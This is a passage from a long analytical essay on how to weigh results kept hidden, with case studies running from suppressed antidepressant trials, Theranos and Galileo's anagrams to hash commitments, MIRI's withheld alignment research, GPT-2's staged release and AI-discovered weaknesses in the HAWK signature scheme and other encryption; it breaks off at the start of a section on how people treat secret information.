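Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared successful. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful. The 11 papers that contradicted the FDA highlighted a different result from the one the trial had set out to measure, and nine of them left out the original measure altogether.

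When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each drug, including the hidden ones, all 12 drugs still beat a placebo. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If patients' scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs improved scores by 2.5 points more than a placebo in the FDA's data and 3.3 points more in the journals.

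The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients, and experienced companies had run them to international standards. This weakens the possible defence that companies left out trials that had gone wrong. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them. They also ignored articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the "unpublished" results may have appeared there.

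Only 3% of the positive trials went unpublished, compared with 61% of the others, so an unsuccessful trial was about 23 times as likely to remain so. An outsider who knew only that a trial had taken place and was never published could have guessed that it was unsuccessful, and would have been right 22 times out of 23.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published in journals. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 were published as negative, 6 were unpublished, and 2 were combined in a single paper that reported a positive result. The gap between the average benefit in the journals and in the FDA's data halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

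Vilazodone was the worst of the four. Journals had published two trials of it, both successful, but the FDA knew of five others, all of which had failed.

The improvement came after leading journals began in 2005 to refuse to publish trials that companies hadn't registered beforehand, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect. Enforcement has been weak, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

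### Theranos

The Californian start-up Theranos asked people to believe in a hidden result that would make it rich, whereas Exxon and the drug companies hid results that would have hurt them. Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said the company could run hundreds of common tests on a tiny drop of blood. Investors put in more than $700 million, according to HealthExec's *Lessons from Theranos*, and at one point valued the company at $9 billion.

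John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, was one of the first to object publicly. In January 2015 he searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and found only two by Theranos employees, neither related to its technology. *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015) contrasted this with the enthusiastic coverage in newspapers and business magazines. He had shown that outsiders had no way of knowing whether the tests were accurate, but not that they were inaccurate. The Stanford Daily reports that the company's lawyers urged him to recant or soften his criticism, arguing that Theranos was successfully getting FDA approval. That July the FDA cleared one of its tests, for a herpes virus.

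In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Theranos was running most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Federal inspectors said problems at its California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. In 2016 the company voided or corrected tens of thousands of results. According to Simply Statistics' *Update on Theranos* (2016), many of the corrected tests had been run on traditional machines, so the laboratory was apparently making mistakes even with proven equipment. One doctor had sent a patient to the emergency room because of abnormal results that Theranos later corrected to normal.

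Theranos dissolved in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. *A Cautionary Tale*, in a British medical journal, says that the company had performed almost a million blood tests and that its technology "never worked". This is slightly too harsh, given the herpes test, but the performance claim plainly failed.

Some Theranos employees knew that its machines were unreliable. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, told regulators in 2015 that the machines kept failing quality checks. The company therefore had accurate evidence about its technology and was hiding it.

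### Other secretive start-ups

Ioannidis wondered whether Theranos was an exception. In 2019 he and two colleagues, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan, published a survey of 47 healthcare "unicorns", start-ups that investors had valued at more than $1 billion. Eighteen were still private, and 29 had been sold or gone public. According to Muoio's *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data*, they searched PubMed for papers by each company's staff and counted the citations.

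The 18 private companies had published 425 papers and the other 29 had published 413. Only about a tenth of these papers had at least 50 citations, and 22 of the 47 companies had no paper with that many. Three had published nothing. Companies with more papers weren't worth significantly more, so investors don't seem to have rewarded publication.

One investor told Forbes that the survey leaned towards digital companies, though Cahan replied that these made up less than a third of the sample. Another said that publication was only a small part of the checking that start-ups go through. Stealth research can also be sensible for a small company with little time and money, as Ioannidis accepts. More seriously, the survey measured how much companies had published, and a company with no papers may still have a product that works.

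The few companies whose products have since been properly tested did better than Theranos, but their results were mixed. The drug company AbbVie bought Stemcentrx, which had only one highly cited paper, for about $10 billion, and abandoned Stemcentrx's main cancer drug in 2019 after disappointing trials. AstraZeneca bought a majority of Acerta Pharma in a deal worth up to $7 billion, and it later emerged that someone at Acerta had fabricated preclinical data on its leading drug. But the drug worked in patients, and the FDA approved it in 2017 for a type of lymphoma.

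Moderna is the best argument against dismissing secretive companies. It said it would use messenger RNA, which carries genetic instructions, to make patients' own cells produce drugs. In September 2016 Garde, in *Ego, ambition, and turmoil*, called it one of biotech's most secretive start-ups and, according to KFF Health News's summary, found signs of trouble with its most ambitious projects. STAT (2017) reported that in January its chief executive gave a presentation that left out a planned drug for a rare liver disease and focused on vaccines, which a former manager dismissed as "a loss-leader". In 2020 a large trial found Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine 94% effective. Sceptics were right that some projects were in trouble, but they had badly underestimated the technology.

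### Results that hurt and results that help

In these cases, the hidden results that would have hurt their owner were mostly sound, and those that companies advertised to investors did worse:

| Hidden result | Effect on the owner if believed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon's warming forecasts | harmful | held up |
| Tobacco companies' nicotine findings | harmful | held up |
| Unsuccessful antidepressant trials | harmful | held up |
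| Theranos's blood tests | helpful | failed |
| Stemcentrx's cancer drug | helpful | failed |
| Acerta's cancer drug | helpful | held up in part |
| Moderna's messenger RNA | helpful | held up in part |

Exxon's climate research held up better than Theranos's claims because nobody at Exxon stood to gain by exaggerating global warming, whereas Theranos needed investors' money. Makers of secret ciphers, who needed to win customers, also had a poor record.

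But seven cases is a small sample, and most are well known because of how they turned out. Lawyers suing a company look for warnings that proved correct, since an internal false alarm wouldn't help them much. Journalists and prosecutors investigate start-ups that seem to be failing. Both kinds of selection make the difference look larger than it is. The antidepressant trials largely avoid this problem because the FDA had the full list, but they provide almost no evidence about hidden good news, since only one positive trial went unpublished.

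The harmful and helpful results also had different audiences. Exxon's scientists wrote for managers who had to plan around the forecasts, while Holmes spoke to potential investors. The Theranos case suggests that the audience matters a good deal, because the company's internal quality checks were accurate while its announcements were not. But a report written for insiders can also be wrong, as Livermore's early energy figure for the X-ray laser was.

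## Claims sealed in advance and opened later

Theranos hid how its machines worked and gave outsiders no good way to test them. It could have allowed a test while keeping the method secret, since people can often prove they can do something without explaining how. A claimant can also record a secret result in a form they can't alter later, and reveal it once secrecy is no longer needed.

### A contest over cubic equations

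In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won students and jobs by beating rivals in public contests, so a new method was often more useful if kept secret. Around 1515 Scipione del Ferro of Bologna learned to solve equations such as x³ + 6x = 20. He told his student Antonio Maria Fior before he died. Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher in Venice, said he could solve a different kind of cubic equation, and in 1535 Fior challenged him. Each man set the other 30 problems.

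All of Fior's problems were of del Ferro's type. Tartaglia worked out a method for them shortly before the deadline, then solved all 30 in about two hours. Fior solved hardly any of Tartaglia's, which were more varied.

The method solves x³ + 6x = 20 by finding two numbers that differ by 20 and whose product is 8, the cube of a third of 6. These are about 20.392 and 0.392. Their cube roots are about 2.732 and 0.732, which differ by 2, so x is 2. The judges could check this answer without knowing the method, by calculating that 2³ + 6 × 2 = 20.

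Tartaglia's performance claim therefore held up while his method was still secret. The evidence was good because a hostile opponent had chosen the problems. But the contest didn't show who had found the method first, and del Ferro had found it before Tartaglia. Tartaglia confided the method to Gerolamo Cardano in 1539. Cardano later learned of del Ferro's work and published the method in 1545.

Contests work best when answers are hard to find but easy to check. They can't settle a claim that a cipher is secure, so the US government let outside experts read Skipjack's design instead.

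### Anagrams

Astronomers needed a way to claim a discovery while they were still checking it. In the summer of 1610 Galileo looked at Saturn through his telescope and sent other astronomers, including Johannes Kepler, this string of letters:

smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras

In November he rearranged it into *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, with each v counted as a u. It means "I have observed the highest planet to be threefold". (Saturn was the most distant planet anyone knew of.)

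Galileo's claim about Saturn was partly right. He had seen something on each side of the planet, but he mistook it for two smaller bodies, and he was baffled when they disappeared in 1612. The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens worked out the answer and sealed it in 1656 as a list of letters in alphabetical order. In 1659 he revealed its meaning, that Saturn has a thin, flat, tilted ring that doesn't touch the planet. His claim held up. The ring is so thin that it seems to vanish when we see it edge-on.

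Anagrams don't bind their authors very tightly. Before Galileo revealed his sentence, Kepler tried to solve it and got *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, roughly "Hail, twin companions, children of Mars". He concluded that Galileo had found two moons of Mars. Kepler's Latin is poor, but it uses all 37 letters correctly. If somebody else had discovered moons of Mars that autumn, a dishonest Galileo could have opened his anagram that way and claimed to have been first. (Mars does have two moons, which nobody saw until 1877.)

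That December, Galileo used an anagram to seal a second discovery, that Venus has phases like the Moon's. The claim was true, and it was important because it meant that Venus goes round the Sun. But a former student had written to him only six days earlier suggesting that he look for the phases, and historians have argued over whether Galileo had already seen them. The anagram shows what he was willing to claim by that date, but not what evidence he had.

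The English scientist Robert Hooke published several claims as anagrams in 1676. Two years later he revealed that *ceiiinosssttuv* stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning that a spring's stretch is proportional to the force on it. This is true as long as the stretch is small. Another anagram held his rule that the best shape for an arch is a hanging chain turned upside down. That was also right, but Hooke never published the solution, and his editor printed it in 1705, after Hooke's death.

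### How a modern commitment works

Today someone can seal a claim, such as an astronomer's sentence "Saturn has a ring", by publishing a fingerprint of the text computed with a hash function.

1. She picks a long random value, r. Without it, a rival could write out a million plausible sentences about Saturn, hash them all in about a second and see whether any fingerprint matched. If r has 128 bits, each of those sentences has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible fingerprints.
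2. She joins r to the sentence, hashes the result and publishes the fingerprint where other people will keep copies. If the only copy were on her own website, she could replace it later or put a false date on it.
3. When she is ready, she publishes the sentence and r. Anyone can hash them again and compare. Changing "a ring" to "two moons" would produce a different fingerprint.

To cheat, a claimant would have to prepare two sentences with the same fingerprint (a collision) before publishing the fingerprint, then reveal whichever sentence turned out to be true. With a sound hash function and a 224-bit fingerprint, finding a collision takes about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts.

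A commitment proves that the claimant had written the sentence by the time other people copied its fingerprint, but the sentence can still be false. The claimant can also seal many sentences and open only the ones that turn out to be right. For example, a stock market tipster could seal a separate forecast for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of rises and falls over ten weeks, then open only the correct one and appear to have predicted the market. Readers are safer if the claimant publishes a complete list of commitments and promises to open all of them, though there may still be a second, hidden list.

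### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and said the model had already found thousands of serious ones. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a few that programmers had already repaired, including a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system. But more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing them would have helped attackers.

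Software flaws suit a sealed commitment because the danger lies in their details, not in the fact that they exist. Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs, aimed at targets such as web browsers and a phone's lock screen. They promised to release the file behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They admitted in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". On 17 July all 15 were still sealed, though the deadline hadn't yet passed for any flaw reported since early March.

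In May Anthropic started a much larger public ledger of hashes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document that names the software, describes the flaw and gives steps for reproducing it. The listed fields don't include a random value to prevent guessing, but nobody is likely to guess a whole technical report word for word. Once Anthropic opens a document, anyone can download it and check it against the hash. Anthropic also says it never removes a hash, so outsiders can count the claims it hasn't opened.

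The table gives the figures for 2 November 2026. The last three rows come from the security company VulnCheck's count of the ledger's entries in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The other rows come from Anthropic (2026).

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Hashes in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
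| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, according to the dashboard | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | about 1,650 |

VulnCheck treats the 217 fixed entries, about 3% of the ledger, as the ones Anthropic has disclosed. The dashboard shows many more repairs, perhaps partly because Anthropic waits 45 days after a repair before publishing full details.

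The findings that Anthropic has opened look mostly genuine. Many have public security advisories, including flaws in OpenSSL, the PostgreSQL database and the Linux kernel. VulnCheck independently searched public records and found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Attackers had used only two of them, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. This argument is weak, because the programme was meant to fix flaws before attackers found them.

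The claim to have found thousands of serious flaws is harder to judge. In April Carlini and colleagues had human reviews of only 198 reports. They reasoned that if the rest were similar, Claude had found more than a thousand further flaws of critical severity and thousands of high severity. By November, after seven more months of the programme, the outside firms had rated only 189 findings critical and 1,222 high. The firms work slowly and most candidates are still waiting for review, so these figures don't settle whether the forecast was right.

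The 94% of reviewed findings that the firms judged real also needs careful reading, because Anthropic engaged the firms and the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and accepted six, all of low severity, with nine still to assess. But those 34 came from a newer automatic service whose reports no human checks first, so they are weak evidence about the reviewed findings.

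More than a quarter of the ledger's entries are now withdrawn or duplicates. Many of these are harmless. A duplicate is a flaw that Anthropic had already recorded under another hash, and a withdrawal may only mean that someone edited the report. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before opening it, outsiders see only the hash and a date. They can count the claims Anthropic has dropped but can't verify its reasons, so the opened entries make its claims as a whole look better than they are.

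Outsiders also can't fully verify the dates. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says the hash may have been computed later. It updates the ledger in occasional batches, so outsiders can be sure only that a hash existed by the time its batch appeared. This matters because other people sometimes find the same flaws. By September, Garrity had counted 18 opened findings that the maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Without a date they can confirm, outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic learned of such a flaw from the repair.

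Anthropic has also missed some of its own deadlines for publishing flaws. Its policy is to publish a flaw after 90 days, with some exceptions. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten overdue findings in June. That month Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a big problem" that the company was withholding details and asking for trust. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high- and critical-severity flaws were past the deadline, and gave maintainers 30 more days before publishing them.

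Delaying disclosure may well be the responsible choice, since publishing an unrepaired flaw puts the software's users at risk. The delay also lets the claimant decide when the claim is tested. From January 2027 the normal limit will be 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic says that keeping flaws secret for 90 days no longer works because other people's models are increasingly likely to find them too.

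### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, the eleven mathematicians behind the First Proof exercise published ten problems that had come up in their own research, along with encrypted copies of their unpublished proofs. Unlike a hash, an encrypted file contains the whole text, so they only had to release the key to reveal the proofs, which they did on 13 February. Until then, AI developers and amateurs could try the problems without seeing the proofs. Daniel Spielman, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that most papers on how well AI does mathematics come from the companies that make the models, and that this "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

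OpenAI made its own commitment by posting a hash of the file containing its attempts shortly before the answers came out. It said that six of the ten were probably correct, then released the file. After reading the mathematicians' comments, it conceded that one of the six was probably wrong. Google DeepMind said that a majority of the experts it consulted had judged six of its solutions correct, though the experts disagreed about one.

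Those are the developers' own scores, and there is no official one. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the February round as an informal experiment in which the organisers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the solutions. An early Scientific American article, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, gives its verdict in the title. Sealing the answers prevented copying, but it couldn't prevent people from helping the models. Nature points out that nobody could check whether they had, and OpenAI had said that its staff chose the best of several attempts at some problems.

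Later in 2026, First Proof itself ran four AI systems on a second set of ten problems, without human help, and had 30 mathematicians vet the results. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the referees accepted six of the ten proofs from one academic system, with minor revisions at most. In the same analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of nine problems in a single attempt each, at about $12 a problem, compared with $350 for the academic system. These results make February's claims of five or six out of ten somewhat more plausible, but they are only a loose check because the problems and systems were different.

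## AI safety research that was withheld, and what became known of it

AI safety groups that withhold research have mostly described it without giving a release date, unlike First Proof, which set a date when anyone could read its encrypted answers. Outsiders have learned what became of the hidden work in only a few well-documented cases. Only one of the cases below, the programme that the Berkeley nonprofit MIRI began in 2017, concerns a method for making AI systems safe. The others are a language model that OpenAI held back and several attacks on encryption that AI models found.

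### MIRI's hidden programme

MIRI wanted to understand what it would take for a very capable AI system to pursue the goals its builders intended. It called this work "deconfusion", by which it meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a student today can learn to reason correctly about infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700.

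Developers train most modern AI by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the resulting system by hand, so it is hard to tell what it is aiming at. In its new programme, MIRI looked for an alternative whose workings people could understand from the start. Its staff tested their ideas in software, much of it written in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

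When MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep results internal by default, its director, Nate Soares, used two comparisons to explain the danger of publishing. The first was interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, so a square with sides of 2.9 to 3.1 metres has an area of 8.41 to 9.61 square metres. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and Soares thought publishing something like it would be harmless. The second was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, so publishing something like it could be dangerous. He couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

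Soares also had practical reasons for secrecy. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in private because they no longer shied away from ideas that might be dangerous. Explaining half-formed ideas to strangers took time, and he thought it would help few of them. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

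Most of these reasons apply equally to good and bad research, so the policy by itself was little evidence of the work's quality. The exception is Soares's wish to be free of pressure to justify MIRI's intuitions to a wide audience. That pressure is tiresome, but it is one way researchers find out that they are wrong. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outside scholars and more difficulty attracting staff and donors.

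Soares called the hidden work "blue sky" research and conceded that practical demonstrations gave it only weak support. But he wrote that nobody involved expected it to die soon, and that some hoped it might eventually let researchers tackle all the basic problems of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Soares made one much more definite claim, that he had solved the original version of the *tiling agents* problem. The problem concerns a program that designs its own replacement, which designs another, and so on. Before handing over control, each program requires a proof that its replacement's reasoning is reliable. But a theorem in logic shows that no consistent system of mathematical proof can prove in general that whatever it proves is true. A program that requires such a proof can therefore approve only a replacement that reasons in a weaker system than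 its own, so each generation is weaker than the last. Soares said a paper describing his solution would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually."

The effort was small. MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019. In *2018 in review* (2019), it reported three hires so far and said a total of six to eight by the end of 2019 was most likely. The whole institute spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and the hidden programme had been its largest focus for several years.

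### What MIRI said about the failure

At the end of 2019 MIRI still described its progress on the programme as steady, though its concrete results had been disappointing. A year later MIRI (2020) reported "limited progress". Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work, which MIRI supported on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022. By early 2024 MIRI expected to prioritise policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough.

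Soares's verdict is believable because a charity has little to gain from telling donors that its favourite project failed. Exxon's warming forecasts were credible for a similar reason. But the verdict comes entirely from the people who did the work, and they were saying that they had lost hope in the method, not that the method had failed a test. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

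Other researchers would need to know whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had executed it badly. Another team might succeed with the same ideas if only the execution was at fault, but would waste years reinventing a wrong theory. In its announcement, MIRI did not describe the designs it had tried or the experiments that had disappointed it. There may be a good reason for leaving these out, since even a failed idea can be an information hazard, but the omission meant that outsiders got almost no scientific benefit from the failure.

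MIRI published other research during these years. In 2020 it highlighted Cartesian frames, a way to describe a decision-maker without fixing in advance where it ends and its surroundings begin, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration. Both came from programmes that ran parallel to the withheld one, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole, so they can't be treated as a sample of the withheld research.

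MIRI did not highlight Soares's paper on tiling agents that year. His claim is easier to test than anything else MIRI said about its private research, because logicians could check a proof without learning anything about the rest. The claim is undecided until they have a proof. MIRI itself said that its broader hope for the programme had failed, although it had hedged that hope heavily.

### Should donors credit work they can't see?

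When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the step was useful "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences (Axios, *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). One consequence was a dispute about how donors should treat withheld work.

A reviewer who compared AI safety groups for donors judged them only by their public output, and seemed to regard a policy of nondisclosure as grounds for ruling a group out. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with MIRI's funding, replied that the first part was fair but the second didn't follow. She compared hidden research to a charity's administrative costs. Donors would like these to be low, other things being equal, but a charity with higher overheads can still do more good per dollar. If a group spends $1 million on public research and $1 million on hidden research,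 a donor can compare its public results with the full $2 million, and the group may still do better than one that publishes everything.

Kosoy's argument seems right. A donor who follows it gives hidden work no weight, which stops groups from raising money by hinting at unseen results. But a group can then improve its standing by publishing things it should keep secret, or by avoiding subjects that might require secrecy. Kosoy said she mostly avoided this conflict in her own research by dropping lines of work she thought would increase the danger and publishing nearly everything else.

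In hindsight, it would have been about right to give MIRI's hidden programme no credit. The foundation Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, more than all the other donations MIRI reported that year combined. It may have had other reasons for the grant, including MIRI's public research.

Former staff also disagreed with MIRI about the effects of secrecy inside the organisation. One former researcher described a rule against asking colleagues what they were working on. The rule hid only who was on a secret project, and the researcher thought that information was far too little for anyone to build a dangerous AI from. Letting people say they were on a secret project, without naming it, would have protected the ideas just as well. The researcher suspected that the rule's real effect, and perhaps its purpose, was to isolate people and make them easier to control.

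Someone else in the discussion suggested that many staff had found silence easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. The former researcher answered that the rule was compulsory. This is one person's account, and the motive is a guess, but people can't find mistakes in work they aren't allowed to ask about. MIRI's secrecy may have encouraged bolder ideas while reducing the number of colleagues who could say that an idea was bad.

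### GPT-2

OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019, three months after MIRI's announcement, it acted on this by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The full model had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It did publish a paper, some samples of the model's writing and a version less than a tenth of the full size.

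OpenAI claimed that GPT-2 wrote unusually good text and that releasing it could be dangerous, and outsiders had to judge both claims at once. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November.

The claim about the model's writing held up when the full version became available for anyone to test in November. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates of Brown University, had already released a model of the same size in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. They learned most of what they needed from OpenAI's published paper, so withholding the model delayed public access to one of its size by about six months.

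The warning about misuse is harder to judge. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, so the warning had some basis. But in a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Holding back the full model for three more months can't have prevented much deception.

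The lack of visible misuse is also rather weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, because people who post machine-written spam don't label it, and the delay may have prevented some misuse. In 2024 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used its later, much stronger models for covert propaganda. OpenAI seems to have been right about where the technology was heading but too worried about GPT-2. However, it had warned only of what people could do with the model, so almost nothing that happened afterwards could have proved the warning wrong.

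### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme intended to stay secure against quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard until July 2026. That June, Anthropic privately showed HAWK's designers an attack that the Claude Mythos Preview model had found. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July.

HAWK relies on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points. In a square grid, you can get from any point to any other by taking steps along the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), forwards or backwards. You can also do it with longer slanting arrows, such as (2, 1) and (3, 2). Suppose the owner of a key keeps these two slanting arrows secret and publishes three numbers: their squared lengths, 5 and 13, and their dot product, 8, which depends on the angle between them. An attacker wants to find combinations of the hidden arrows that have length 1. Twice the first arrow minus the second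 works, because its squared length is 4 × 5 − 4 × 8 + 13 = 1. Trial and error can find this combination in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, one of the two full-strength versions, uses a lattice with 1,024 dimensions.

The attack exploits symmetry. If you swap the two coordinates of every point, the square grid looks the same, and only the points on the diagonal stay where they were. An attacker who knew how this swap acted on the hidden arrows could search along a line instead of a plane. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that an extra symmetry of HAWK's lattice would reduce the search to about half as many dimensions, but they hadn't found one that an attacker could use.

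Claude found a way to build a second lattice from the public key in which the missing symmetry appears as one of the shortest arrows. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, show that an attacker can get the key by repeatedly finding the shortest arrow in lattices of n/2 + 1 dimensions, which is 257 for HAWK-512. Anthropic's estimates of the work required fell accordingly:

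| Version | Before | After | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

The two full-strength versions of HAWK are still far too hard to break in practice. In these estimates, the attack reduces the exponent by 28% to 41%. Anthropic said the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, which is a fair description of the change in the size of the lattice problem but overstates the fall in the exponent.

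This result was unusually easy to check. Anthropic released a program that recovers an equivalent HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. Anyone can generate a new key, run the program on it, and see whether the official reference software accepts a signature made with the recovered key. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, because the obvious repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would have made it uncompetitive. The designers were well placed to judge the attack, since they knew HAWK best and had good reason to look for a mistake.

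They also thought the discovery was modest. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Anthropic's secret lead over open research therefore probably lasted only weeks.

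An openly published attack on HAWK turned out to be wrong. On 25 June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described a method that would have been far faster than Anthropic's if four unproven assumptions were true. The method guesses at random until it finds an easy case, so its speed depends on how rare those cases are. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), he reports that 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded on a toy version of size 8, and none of 51 on size 16. As the size grew, easy cases became rare much faster than the fourth assumption allowed. By 30 June, Nelson and colleagues had acknowledged the mistake.

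They had been careful not to say that HAWK was broken, and because they published their method, they received a correction within five days. If a company had announced the same result but withheld the details, outsiders would have had no way to find the error. Anthropic avoided this problem with HAWK because it seems to have made no public claim until it was ready to release the proof and the code, so nobody outside the small group it consulted had to decide whether to believe a result they couldn't see.

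Safety methods are much harder to verify than a cryptographic result like the HAWK attack. Recovering one key proves that an attack works, but no single demonstration can prove that a training method makes a model safe. Even in cryptography, few results are as easy to check as the HAWK attack. Anthropic also announced that Claude had made the best attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it from start to finish. Claude came up with the idea in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

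In the same announcement, Anthropic described several results without releasing the evidence. One was an attack on a shortened version of LEA, an efficient cipher for small devices. Anthropic said the attack recovered the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. It was fairly confident in this result because it could pick a random key and check that the attack found it, but readers in July had no evidence of this beyond Anthropic's statement.

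### More encryption findings in late 2026

Anthropic used much the same procedure that autumn for a finding about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published them on 30 November. This time, however, word of the finding got out before publication. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and alarmed chatter. Two days before publication, the *Guardian* reported that AI companies were withholding discoveries that could upend the security of the whole internet.

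The papers were much less alarming. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that they describe a method for quantum computers that beats known attacks only in theory. A review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking the encryption in actual use would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. Three further papers from Anthropic strengthened the case for a slower alternative.

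On 2 December three US agencies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed three days later that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. The rumours may have been about these findings, so it would have been premature to dismiss them as empty on 30 November.

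Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms and do not intend to publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They say the public faces no immediate threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The companies' claim to have found these flaws has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Separate reports from two companies are somewhat better evidence than a report from one, though the two issued a joint statement after consulting the same officials. They have also moved up their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests they believe their claim.

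## How much to discount a result nobody outside can see

Readers of Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement about online encryption had to decide how much to believe a result they couldn't examine. Hardly anyone calculates this. Most people rely on a general sense of whether secret information deserves extra trust, which psychologists have tested in a few experiments.

### How people treat information marked secret

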